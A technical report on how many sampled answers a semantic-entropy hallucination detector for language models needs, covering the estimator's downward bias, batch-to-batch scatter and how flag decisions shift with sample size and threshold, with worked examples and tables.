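# How many samples a consistency-based hallucination detector needs

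## How sampling several answers is used to detect hallucinations

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers. A hallucination is an output that reads well but is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. Consistency-based detectors send the same question to the model several times, compare the replies, and treat disagreement as a warning of hallucination. Most reduce the disagreement to one number, an estimate of *semantic entropy*, and most compute it from five or ten replies. Whether that is enough replies depends on what the estimate is for.

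In this report, a sample is one answer to a question, drawn at random from the model. N is the number of samples per question, and a batch is those N samples scored together.

Disagreement between sampled answers is a warning sign because a model tends to spread probability across many answers when its training text contains little about the subject. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "Lionel Messi is a". Messi appears often in training text, so "footballer" gets most of the probability and repeated samples agree. After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread almost evenly across many professions, so each sample can name a different one. The model still gives an answer, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes to training objectives that reward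 a fluent answer over declining to give one.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term "confabulations" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model was asked for the molecular target of the drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect answer, KRAS G12D. Confabulations are only one kind of hallucination. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, and Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford news release (2024) that the method misses consistent mistakes.

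A model's sampled answers tend to differ more when it is wrong. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, drew ten answers per question and counted the distinct meanings among them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model gave an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when its answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The gap was narrower on CoQA, where the model can read a supporting passage, at 1.27 against 1.77. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the underlying assumption on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and the writing of database queries. They found wide support for the idea that a correct answer tends to resemble the other answers to its question more than an incorrect one does. This tendency is weaker in some models. According to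 *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), models tuned to follow instructions may give similar answers, and so have low entropy, even when they are uncertain.

### From ten answers to one score

The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues has become the standard version. It depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while near 0 the software picks the most likely token almost every time. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1, but keep at most the 50 most likely tokens and, of those, only enough to cover 90% of the probability. They draw one more answer at temperature 0.1, treat it as the model's best answer, and mark it right or wrong. These settings help define the quantity being estimated. Higher temperature makes answers more varied and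 less accurate, and Kuhn and colleagues had obtained their best detection at 0.5.

Next, the software groups the answers by meaning. Counting distinct strings would exaggerate the disagreement, because answers such as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" have the same meaning despite their different wording. The software treats two answers as equivalent if each one, read together with the question, logically implies the other. This test, called two-way entailment, separates "1 October 1998" from "1998", because the first implies the second but not the reverse. A smaller language model trained to judge entailment (usually DeBERTa) can do the checking, or a general-purpose model can be prompted to do it. The software sorts greedily, comparing each new answer with one representative of each existing cluster in turn, adding it to the first cluster that matches, and starting a new cluster if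 none does.

Suppose the question is where a minor painter was born, and ten samples come back. Six name Lyon in various wordings, three name Grenoble, one names Dijon. The clusters have sizes 6, 3 and 1, and the observed frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, equals −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the meanings and p is the probability of each. Here that gives

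−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning would score 0, and ten answers with ten meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30.

Finally, the detector compares the score with a threshold set by the user. At a threshold of 0.8 nats, it flags the painter's birthplace as untrustworthy, but at 1.0 it does not flag it. A system can respond to a flag by refusing to answer, warning the reader, or looking up the answer.

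The sorting step can make errors, which directly affect the score. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, their entailment checker agreed with the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives cases where two accurate descriptions of the same process fail the two-way test because they order the information differently. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm from the date example above, where some samples gave the day of a launch and others only the year. Checkers also make the opposite error. One treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

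*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting paraphrases into separate clusters raises the entropy and merging distinct meanings lowers it. In the painter example, the score rises from 0.90 to 1.31 if the checker splits the six Lyon answers into two groups of three, and falls to 0.67 if it instead groups Grenoble with Dijon. Extra samples do not correct these errors, because a larger batch sorted by a faulty rule gives a steadier estimate of the wrong quantity.

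### Counting answers or weighting them

The calculation above uses only the counts, so it requires only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues call it discrete semantic entropy. Statisticians would call it a plug-in estimate, because it puts observed frequencies into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities.

Their main version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. The software multiplies the token probabilities in each answer to get the probability of the whole answer. It then adds up the answer probabilities within each meaning cluster, divides by the total over all clusters so that the shares sum to one, and takes the entropy of the shares. If the Lyon answers held 80% of the total, the Grenoble answers 16% and the Dijon answer 4%, the same ten samples would score 0.60 nats instead of 0.90.

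Each extra token makes the product of token probabilities smaller, which lowers the weight of long answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of summing them, though they admit this has "little theoretical justification". The resulting weights are no longer the model's actual probabilities for the answers, so the weighted and counted scores can converge to different values as N grows.

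Weighting also requires the model's output probabilities, which commercial services do not always provide. GPT-4 did not expose them when Farquhar and colleagues began their experiments. In their tests on open models, the weighted and counted forms detected errors about equally well. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compare the two forms in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* and treat the counted form as the natural choice when only text is available.

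### Why five or ten

The early papers used more varied numbers of samples than the later ones. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in February 2023 with ten answers per question, and judged that fewer than twenty often suffice. Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT a month later with twenty samples. It measures how far the other samples support or contradict each sentence of a passage, and does not compute an entropy. They found that detection kept improving as they added samples, but by less each time. With ChatGPT judging support, going from four samples to twenty raised the rank correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.76 to 0.78.

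Farquhar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) sampled ten answers for each single question. For biographies, they used fewer per question. They broke each text into factual claims, had a model write six questions per claim, computed the entropy for each question from three new answers plus the original claim, and averaged over the questions. In the accompanying blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the Oxford research group OATML tells users that "5 or so is plenty".

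The usual number of samples has hardly changed since then. McCabe and colleagues call ten the "typical" sample size, and Raveendran and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still say that typical experiments use ten. Two benchmarks give every sampling method five samples: *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 17 datasets, and *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which covers small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) is an exception. It uses 25 samples, but they had already been generated for another part of the study.

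Sampling several answers is slow because each one requires another full run of the model. Li and colleagues timed their detectors on up to 100 examples with a 3-billion-parameter model. Semantic entropy from five samples took 443.8 seconds, while perplexity, a score that reuses the token probabilities of the answer already given, took 4.5 seconds. A simpler entropy measure computed from the same five samples, without sorting them by meaning, took 435.3 seconds, so nearly all the time went into generating text. OATML puts the total computation at roughly ten times that of a plain answer. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) count the need for five or more runs as a limitation of consistency methods and propose a score that needs only one.

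The number of comparisons needed to sort the answers can grow faster than N. In the worst case, no two answers agree and every answer must be compared with every other. This takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, each in two directions: 10 for five samples, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. The greedy method needs only 12 comparisons for the painter's ten answers if the Lyon answers come first and the Dijon answer last. Sorting adds little computation at the usual sample sizes with a small checker, but it adds much more for batches in the hundreds or when a large model does the comparing.

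### What the samples have to be enough for

None of this settles whether ten samples are enough, because published studies measure success in different ways. A few statistical terms help distinguish these measures. An estimator is a rule that turns a batch into a number, and the counted and weighted entropies are two estimators. Both estimate the true semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the model's whole distribution over meanings and which nobody observes directly. The estimate changes from batch to batch, even for the same question. Bias is the average estimate over many batches minus the true value. Variance is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Mean squared error is their mean squared distance from the true value, and it equals the square of the bias plus the variance. If the true entropy is 1.2 nats and the estimates average 1.0 with a standard deviation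 of 0.2, the bias is −0.2, the variance is 0.04, and the mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Someone who needs the entropy itself, for example to compare two models or to report how uncertain a model is about a medical question, needs an estimate with a low mean squared error. McCabe and colleagues measure this error by comparing estimates from ten samples with the weighted entropy from 100 samples, which they use in place of the true value. The counted form tends to underestimate the entropy.

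Most papers on hallucination detection report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues report 0.790 for semantic entropy, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. An AUROC below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get the higher scores, which Cherif found with semantic entropy on small models.

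AUROC depends only on the order in which the detector ranks the questions. An estimator that was 0.3 nats too low on every question would have a poor mean squared error but the same AUROC as one without that bias. AUROC is also calculated over hundreds of questions, so a few badly scored ones barely change it. A good AUROC at N = 10 is therefore weak evidence that the entropy values are accurate. Accurate values don't guarantee a good AUROC either, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

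Pooling doesn't help a person who has asked only one question. For that person, it matters whether a second batch of answers would have led to the same flag. With a threshold of 0.95 nats, the answer about the painter passes with a score of 0.90. If one of the six Lyon answers had been Dijon instead, the split would have been 5, 3 and 2, and the score of 1.03 would have raised a flag. Xiao and colleagues met a related problem when they tested the consistency assumption question by question, and they warn that a single question may not supply enough data for a statistically significant result. The number of samples needed for a dependable flag also differs between questions. A rough estimate is enough when the true entropy is far from the threshold, but even a large batch can fall on either side when it is close, and the user cannot tell beforehand which case applies.

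## Why a few samples make a model look more certain than it is

The plug-in estimate of semantic entropy varies from batch to batch, and it is too low on average whenever a model could give more than one meaning. The errors therefore do not cancel over many questions.

Suppose a model gives two meanings with equal probability, so that the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a detector draws two answers. The answers differ half of the time, which gives the correct estimate of 0.69, and agree the rest of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. The observed frequency of each meaning is 0, ½ or 1 and averages ½, which is correct, so the error comes from the entropy formula.

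### Why the average is too low

In that formula, a meaning with probability p contributes −p ln p. This function is concave, so a straight line between any two points on its curve lies below the curve. By Jensen's inequality, when p varies at random, the average of a concave function of p is at most the function's value at the average p. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) applies this inequality to entropy.

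1. The average plug-in estimate is a sum over meanings. Each term is the average of −q ln q, where q is the observed frequency of that meaning.
2. By Jensen's inequality, each term is at most −q ln q evaluated at the average of q.
3. The average of q is the true probability p, because every sample has probability p of landing on that meaning. The sum is therefore at most −Σ p ln p, the true entropy.

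The two sides are equal only if the model always gives the same meaning. In *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*, Grassberger attributes the result to chance fluctuations, which make a distribution look less uniform, and therefore lower in entropy, than it is.

A single batch can still score too high. If a model gives one meaning 99% of the time and another 1%, the true entropy is 0.06 nats. In about 9% of ten-answer batches the rare meaning appears exactly once, and the score is 0.33. In about 90% it does not appear, and the score is 0. The average over all batches is 0.03.

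Concavity also explains why the average estimate rises with N. Removing each answer in turn from a batch of ten leaves ten batches of nine. The frequencies in the full batch are the average of the frequencies in the smaller ones, so by concavity its entropy is at least the average of theirs. For the painter's birthplace, with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the full batch has an entropy of 0.90 and the smaller batches average 0.88. Each smaller batch is itself a random batch of nine, so the average estimate at N = 9 cannot exceed the average at N = 10. Paninski (2003) proved in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* that the average always increases with N when more than one outcome is possible.

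### How large the error is

The bias of the plug-in estimate equals minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. When the frequencies are close to the probabilities, it is approximately Σ (q − p)²/(2p). The average of (q − p)² is p(1 − p)/N, so each meaning contributes (1 − p)/(2N). Adding these up over all K meanings gives the first-order formula:

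bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2N).

Schürmann's *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* credits the formula to George Miller, who published it in 1955. The individual probabilities cancel, so the predicted bias depends only on the number of meanings and the number of samples, and doubling the number of samples halves it.

A model with five equally likely meanings is a convenient test case because we can calculate the average entropy estimate exactly from the binomial distribution. The true entropy is ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

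| Samples (N) | Average estimate | Exact bias | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | −1.05 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 1.12 | −0.49 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 1.38 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 1.50 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 1.59 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

At N = 5 the average estimate is almost a third below the true entropy, and the formula accounts for most of the gap. Schürmann also gives the next term of the expansion, (1 − Σ 1/p)/(12N²), which he attributes to Bernard Harris. At N = 5 this term is −0.08, which brings the predicted bias to −0.48.

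Part of this shortfall comes from meanings that never appear. A batch of five samples misses 1.6 of the five meanings on average, and only 4% of such batches contain them all. The rest comes from uneven counts. At N = 10, 52% of batches contain all five meanings, but the score reaches 1.61 only if each meaning appears exactly twice, which happens in about 1% of batches.

Averaging the scores of several small batches does not remove the bias. For this model, ten separate batches of ten answers would average about 1.38, while sorting the same hundred answers as one batch would give about 1.59.

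The formula fails when the model has many rare meanings. Suppose one meaning has probability 0.9 and a hundred others have probability 0.001 each. The true entropy is 0.79 nats. At N = 10 the formula gives a bias of −100/20, or −5 nats, which is impossible because an entropy estimate cannot fall below zero. The exact average estimate is 0.32 nats, so the real bias is −0.47. Paninski proved that the formula becomes accurate when even the rarest meaning has a large expected count, but here that count is 0.01. He also showed that the size of the bias never exceeds ln(1 + (K − 1)/N). For this model that limit is 2.40 nats, which is too loose to be much use. In practice a user does not know K, so neither expression can be applied directly.

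The bias depends on the distribution, so it lowers the entropy estimate more for some questions than for others. A question with two equally likely meanings has a true entropy of 0.69, and one with five has 1.61, a gap of 0.92. At N = 5 their average estimates are 0.58 and 1.12, so the gap shrinks to 0.54. The order can also change. The model with a hundred rare meanings has a higher true entropy than the model with two equally likely ones, 0.79 against 0.69, but from ten samples their average estimates are 0.32 and 0.64, so a detector would usually rank them in the wrong order.

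### The highest score a batch can reach

N answers can show at most N meanings, even if the model could produce more. The plug-in estimate of entropy therefore cannot exceed ln N, the value it reaches when all the answers differ in meaning. This limit is 1.61 nats for five answers and 2.30 for ten. If the true entropy is above ln N, every batch of N answers underestimates it.

Suppose a model's answers to a question had 500 equally likely meanings, with a true entropy of 6.21 nats. In 91% of ten-answer batches, all the answers would differ in meaning, and the estimated entropy would be 2.30 nats. Repeated batches would therefore give nearly the same estimate, about 3.91 nats too low. Paninski warns that when there are many more possible outcomes than samples, error bars based on the scatter of the estimates are far too narrow.

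Some detectors scale the score by its ceiling. Cherif divides semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so the result runs from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that no two answers agreed. With five samples, a model with five equally likely meanings and a model with 500 can both score 1. The ceiling also matters when N changes but a threshold in nats stays the same. With a threshold of 1.7, a detector can flag answers if it draws ten samples but not if it draws five.

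### Why no estimator is free of bias

A better formula could reduce the bias, but Paninski proved that no formula can remove it for every distribution. An estimator assigns a number to each possible batch of answers, and its average is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its batch. The probability of a batch is a product of N probabilities, one for each answer, so the average is a polynomial in the probabilities of the meanings. Entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so the two cannot be equal for every distribution.

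Take two meanings with probabilities p and 1 − p, and two samples. An estimator can assign a score a to two answers with the first meaning, b to two with the second, and c to one of each. Its average is

ap² + b(1 − p)² + 2cp(1 − p),

which is at most a quadratic curve in p. Larger batches allow polynomials of higher degree, and these can follow the entropy curve more closely. None can match it exactly, because the entropy curve is infinitely steep at p = 0 and a polynomial never is.

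The proof allows an estimator that is unbiased for one particular distribution. For example, a rule that always returns 1.61 is unbiased for five equally likely meanings, but it is useless for other distributions. A cautious user also has no useful estimator that errs only upwards on average. If K meanings are equally likely, the entropy is ln K, the largest value possible. An estimator that stays within the possible range and is never too low on average must therefore return ln K for every batch of answers.

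A later section covers estimators with less bias than the plug-in, but Grassberger notes that the statistical errors become very large as the bias approaches zero.

### The shortfall in real models

The proofs show that some underestimation must occur, but not how much occurs when language models answer ordinary questions. McCabe and colleagues measured it on five open models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions:

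- HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, general question sets with one reference answer per question, from which they took subsets
- BioASQ, 4,719 biomedical questions with between 1 and 15 reference answers each
- POTATO, 131 questions they generated with GPT-4-turbo so that each has several correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven.

McCabe and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens. Farquhar and colleagues do discard them, which probably removes some rare meanings and makes the bias smaller. For each question, McCabe and colleagues divided the plug-in estimate at N = 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 by their reference value, the weighted entropy of 100 answers. They left out questions where the reference was zero. At typical sample sizes the average ratio was below 1, as the theory predicts. A ratio close to 1 at N = 100 would not show that the bias had gone, because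 the estimate and the reference would both use 100 answers.

They also reported the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate from ten answers:

| Questions | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mistral v0.3 (7B) | Phi-3.5 (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| POTATO | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.71 | 1.91 |
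| BioASQ | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.82 |

The square root of each figure gives a typical error in nats, which ranges from 0.30 for Gemma 3 on HotpotQA to 1.43 for Mistral on BioASQ. The Mistral error is large for a score that cannot exceed 2.30. These errors include scatter between batches as well as bias.

A model's error can vary with the set of questions. Gemma 3 has the smallest error in the table on HotpotQA and one of the largest on BioASQ. This fits the first-order formula if biomedical questions draw more distinct meanings from the model. The formula depends on the number of meanings the model could give, which may differ from the number of correct answers. When a person sorted 100 GPT-4o-mini answers to each POTATO question, the two numbers were only weakly related across questions.

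A batch of samples can easily miss a meaning even when there are only a few meanings. McCabe and colleagues considered a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third most common is a third as likely, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of 0.088. It appears just under once on average in ten samples, and 40% of ten-sample batches miss it.

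### Why answer probabilities do not remove it

The weighted form of semantic entropy uses the model's own probabilities instead of counts, but McCabe and colleagues found that it follows the counted form closely and underestimates the reference in the same way.

The model looks too certain because the detector makes the cluster shares sum to one. In the implementation by Li and colleagues, for example, the weights sum to one over the sampled answers alone, so a meaning outside the batch gets zero weight, just as it gets a zero count in the counted form. Suppose the model would name Marseille as the painter's birthplace 10% of the time. A batch of ten answers has a 35% chance of missing Marseille, and both forms then divide its share among Lyon, Grenoble and Dijon. The original answer probabilities contain some information about how much is missing, but making the shares sum to one discards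 it.

The count-based and probability-weighted forms also assign similar shares to the meanings that appear. McCabe and colleagues compared them for every combination of model and question set, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares was at most 0.018 and usually well below 0.01. The weights did help on three POTATO questions where Gemma 3 gave a very rare second meaning within its first ten answers. Counting gave this meaning too large a share, and weighting by probability reduced it.

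### Errors in the reference and in the sorting

The reference value in this experiment is also a plug-in estimate, made from 100 answers, so it is biased downwards and the true shortfall is larger than the measured one. McCabe and colleagues defend using 100 answers by showing that, well before the hundredth, adding ten more changed the distribution over meanings very little. If the first-order formula holds, the bias at N = 100 is only a tenth of the bias at N = 10, and the reference is good enough.

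Comparing a small sample with a larger one works less well when much of the probability lies in rare meanings, because new ones keep appearing slowly as more answers are sampled. In the example with a hundred meanings of probability 0.001 each, the true entropy is 0.79, but the average estimate is 0.32 at N = 10 and 0.55 at N = 100. Comparing ten answers with a hundred would therefore reveal only about half of the shortfall at N = 10.

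*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that new meanings keep appearing as more answers are sampled. The study drew 100 answers per question from four models and counted the distinct meanings in smaller subsets. Subsets of ten contained on average 3.65 fewer meanings than the full hundred, and subsets of fifty contained 1.54 fewer. The effect on entropy is smaller than these counts suggest, because a meaning that appears once in a hundred answers adds only 0.05 nats. Some of the additional meanings may also be paraphrases that the software wrongly counted as new.

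McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that such failures push the score up, whereas taking few samples pushes it down. They tested their entailment checker against human sorting of the POTATO answers. On questions where the person had put all the answers into one group, the checker could err only by splitting them, and it agreed with the person on 89% of pairs. Moving 6 of 100 equivalent answers into a second cluster would produce about the same 11% error rate and raise the score from 0 to 0.23 nats.

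The main experiment cannot detect this problem because it used the same checker to sort the answers for both the estimate and the reference. Suppose a model always gives the same meaning in one of two equally common wordings, and the checker treats them as different meanings. The reference from a very large sample would be 0.69 nats, and the average estimate from ten answers would be 0.64. The comparison would show an underestimate of 0.05, when the estimate is actually 0.64 too high because the true entropy is 0. The results of McCabe and colleagues therefore measure sampling error, but do not establish that semantic entropy as computed in practice is too low overall.

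Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, studied the sorting error separately. He generated sentences that listed a man's hobbies in different orders, so he knew which sentences had the same meaning. Six language models judged whether pairs of sentences were equivalent, and an algorithm that was given the correct number of groups used those judgments to sort the sentences. Liu then compared the resulting entropy with the entropy of the correct grouping.

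With three meanings in proportions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the correct entropy is 1.03 nats. When GPT-3.5-turbo was the judge, the average error fell from 0.06 with 30 sentences to 0.00 with 70. A Llama 3.2 model recognised only 17% of the equivalent pairs, and its error rose from 0.36 to 0.44. Ministral-3B judged 77% of the non-equivalent pairs to be the same, and its error was 0.22 with 30 sentences, 0.27 with 50 and 0.13 with 70. More samples reliably brought the score close to the correct value only when the judge could distinguish the meanings.

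## How the score and the flag change from one batch to the next

Suppose a model answers a question with one meaning 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, which gives a true entropy of 0.33 nats. In a batch of ten samples, the rarer meaning is absent 35% of the time, for a plug-in score of 0. It appears once 39% of the time, for a score of 0.33, and twice 19% of the time, for a score of 0.50. Two batches from the same unchanged model can therefore get quite different scores.

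The average score is 0.27, so the bias is only −0.06, but the standard deviation between batches is 0.21. For a question like this one, with two meanings, one clearly more likely than the other, this variation accounts for more than 90% of the mean squared error.

### How widely the scores scatter

Paninski splits the plug-in estimate into two parts. The first is the average of −ln p over the samples, where p is the true probability of the sample's meaning. The second, which he subtracts, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that causes the bias. In the example, each sample with the common meaning contributes 0.11 to the average and each sample with the rare one contributes 2.30. An average of N independent numbers has 1/N of the variance of a single number, which gives

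variance ≈ Var(−ln p)/N = [Σ p (ln p)² − H²]/N,

where H is the true entropy. Paninski traces the result to a 1959 paper by Basharin. For the 90/10 question the numerator is 0.43. At N = 10 the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.21, the same as the exact value to two decimal places. At N = 5 it gives 0.29, and the exact value is 0.27. Halving the scatter takes about four times as many samples.

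The score varies more from batch to batch when the distribution over meanings is lopsided than when it is even. With two meanings, the numerator is largest (0.44) at a split of about 92 to 8, so the example is close to the worst case. When all the meanings are equally likely, every sample contributes the same amount and the formula gives zero. The exact standard deviation is then small but not zero (0.08 nats for two equally likely meanings at N = 10), because the divergence also varies from batch to batch.

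A user does not know the true probabilities, and the observed frequencies are a poor substitute. When all the samples in a batch agree, the estimated variance is zero, so the batch appears to have no sampling error. This happens in 35% of ten-sample batches for the 90/10 question.

Antos and Kontoyiannis (2001), in *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions*, give a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the probabilities. It rests on how much one sample can matter:

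1. Changing one sample moves one answer from one cluster to another, so only two terms of the entropy sum change.
2. Each term changes by at most (ln N)/N, so the score changes by at most 2(ln N)/N.
3. If no single sample can move the score far, the score must usually stay near its own average. A standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, turns this into numbers: the variance is at most (ln N)²/N, and the probability that a score lies more than ε from the average is at most 2 exp(−Nε²/(2(ln N)²)).

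The guarantee holds for every distribution, even one with infinitely many meanings, but its limits are too loose to be useful at N = 10. The limit on the variance is 0.53, about twelve times the actual variance for the 90/10 question. The limit on the probability of a deviation above 0.2 nats is 1.93, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Covering 95% of batches under the guarantee requires a margin of 1.98 nats on either side of the average, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 2.30. Narrowing that margin to 0.2 nats would take about 17,600 samples, compared with about 42 under the variance formula for the 90/10 question.

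The largest change one sample can make at N = 10 is 0.33 nats, when one answer breaks a unanimous batch. The proof allows for 0.46, but using the exact figure helps only a little and still leaves a margin of 1.40 nats. The main weakness is that the proof treats every sample as if it always had the largest possible effect. Paninski, who calls the inequality "not particularly tight", replaces the largest effect with the average one. For the 90/10 question at N = 10, this limits the variance to 0.050, close to the exact 0.046. However, calculating the average effect requires the true probabilities, so someone who has only the batch can't use the improved bound.

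### Five samples, seven scores

The counted form of semantic entropy depends only on the cluster sizes, and five samples can form only seven patterns.

| Cluster sizes | Score (nats) | Score divided by ln 5 | Share of batches for the 90/10 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 59% |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 33% |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 8% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 | – |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 0.66 | – |
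| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.83 | – |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 1.00 | – |

The true entropy of the example question is 0.33, but no batch of five samples can produce that score. The nearest possible scores are 0, when all five answers agree, and 0.50, when one differs. Every threshold from 0 up to 0.50 therefore flags the answer if any sample disagrees. Ten samples can form 42 patterns, but if the model's answers have only two meanings, only six different scores are possible.

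Weighting the answers by their probabilities fills in the gaps between the higher scores, but a unanimous batch still has an entropy of 0 because its single cluster has a share of 1. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* found that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. No threshold can catch those errors without also flagging every other unanimous batch.

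### How often the flag is wrong

With a threshold of 0.4 nats, a detector that knew the true entropy of the 90/10 question would not flag it. Any flag is then a sampling error, whether or not the model's answer is correct. The binomial distribution gives the exact rates:

| Samples (N) | All samples agree | Rare answers needed for a flag | Batches flagged | Chance that two batches get different flags |
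|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 1 | 41% | 48% |
| 10 | 35% | 2 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 12% | 3 | 32% | 44% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7 | 23% | 35% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 14 | 12% | 22% |

The error rate rises from ten samples to twenty, although larger batches estimate the entropy more accurately. A batch with two meanings scores above 0.4 when the rarer meaning makes up at least 13.7% of the answers. Because the number of rare answers must be whole, the smallest share that reaches this cut-off is 20% in a batch of five (one answer) or ten (two answers), but 15% in a batch of twenty (three answers). More batches of twenty are therefore flagged, because a smaller share of rare answers is enough.

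The jumps are larger between neighbouring batch sizes. One rare answer in seven (14.3%) triggers a flag, but one in eight (12.5%) does not, so adding an eighth sample cuts the rate of wrong flags from 52% to 19%. The rate then climbs to 42% at N = 14 and drops to 18% at N = 15. A test that compared only N = 10 with N = 14 would make extra samples look harmful. The rate falls in the long run because the observed share of rare answers settles near 10%, but even with a hundred samples, the detector still wrongly flags about one batch in eight.

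### Using a threshold at a different batch size

Thresholds of 0.10 and 0.45 flag exactly the same five-sample batches, so a developer who tunes on batches of that size cannot tell which threshold is better. At N = 20, however, a threshold of 0.10 flags 88% of batches for the 90/10 question, while a threshold of 0.45 flags 13%.

The average score also rises with N, because the bias shrinks. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured such a rise, though to choose a sample size rather than to detect hallucinations. It had a model write formal specifications for 161 programming tasks, grouped the equivalent ones and averaged the semantic entropy over the tasks. The average rose from 1.97 nats at N = 30 to 2.20 at N = 50, an increase of 11.6%. A threshold of 2.1 nats would be above the average score at N = 30 and below it at N = 50.

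Cherif divides the score by ln N, which removes the rising ceiling but does not put all batch sizes on one scale. The entropy of a question with few meanings does not rise with the ceiling, so its divided score drifts towards zero as N grows. For the 90/10 question at N = 10, a threshold of 0.4 nats becomes 0.174 on the divided scale and still flags 26% of batches. At N = 20, the same 0.174 is equivalent to 0.52 nats and flags only 4%. At N = 100, it is equivalent to 0.80 nats, which a model with two meanings can never reach, even if it chooses between them evenly.

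Published thresholds can be on different scales even when the batch sizes match. The OpenHalDet benchmark, by Li and colleagues, uses five samples, as Cherif does, but doesn't divide the entropy by ln 5. A threshold of 0.5 on Cherif's scale therefore corresponds to 0.80 nats on theirs.

N can also vary between questions in the same test. The OpenHalDet detector discards empty answers, and the study of program specifications excludes failed attempts, so some questions have smaller batches and tend to score lower for that reason alone. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found the same problem with the entropy of words in text written by AI agents. In the month when the amount of text varied, the correlation between the amount of text and the entropy was 0.94. The paper corrected for this with rarefaction, which recomputes every entropy at the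 same sample size. A hallucination detector could similarly average each question's score over random subsets as large as the smallest batch. The scores would then be comparable, though all would have the bias of the smallest batch.

### How many flags change in a whole set of questions

Most questions are further from the threshold than the 90/10 example. If an estimate has an error e, its flag differs from the flag based on the true entropy only when the threshold lies between the two values. The true entropy must then be within |e| of the threshold, on one particular side. Let D be the density of questions there, meaning the share of all questions per nat of true entropy. The share of flags that sampling error changes is then at most

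D × average |e|.

The average is over questions near the threshold, and the bound assumes that their errors have roughly the same distribution throughout that region. Two batches disagree only if exactly one of them has the wrong flag, so the share of disagreements is at most twice the share of wrong flags.

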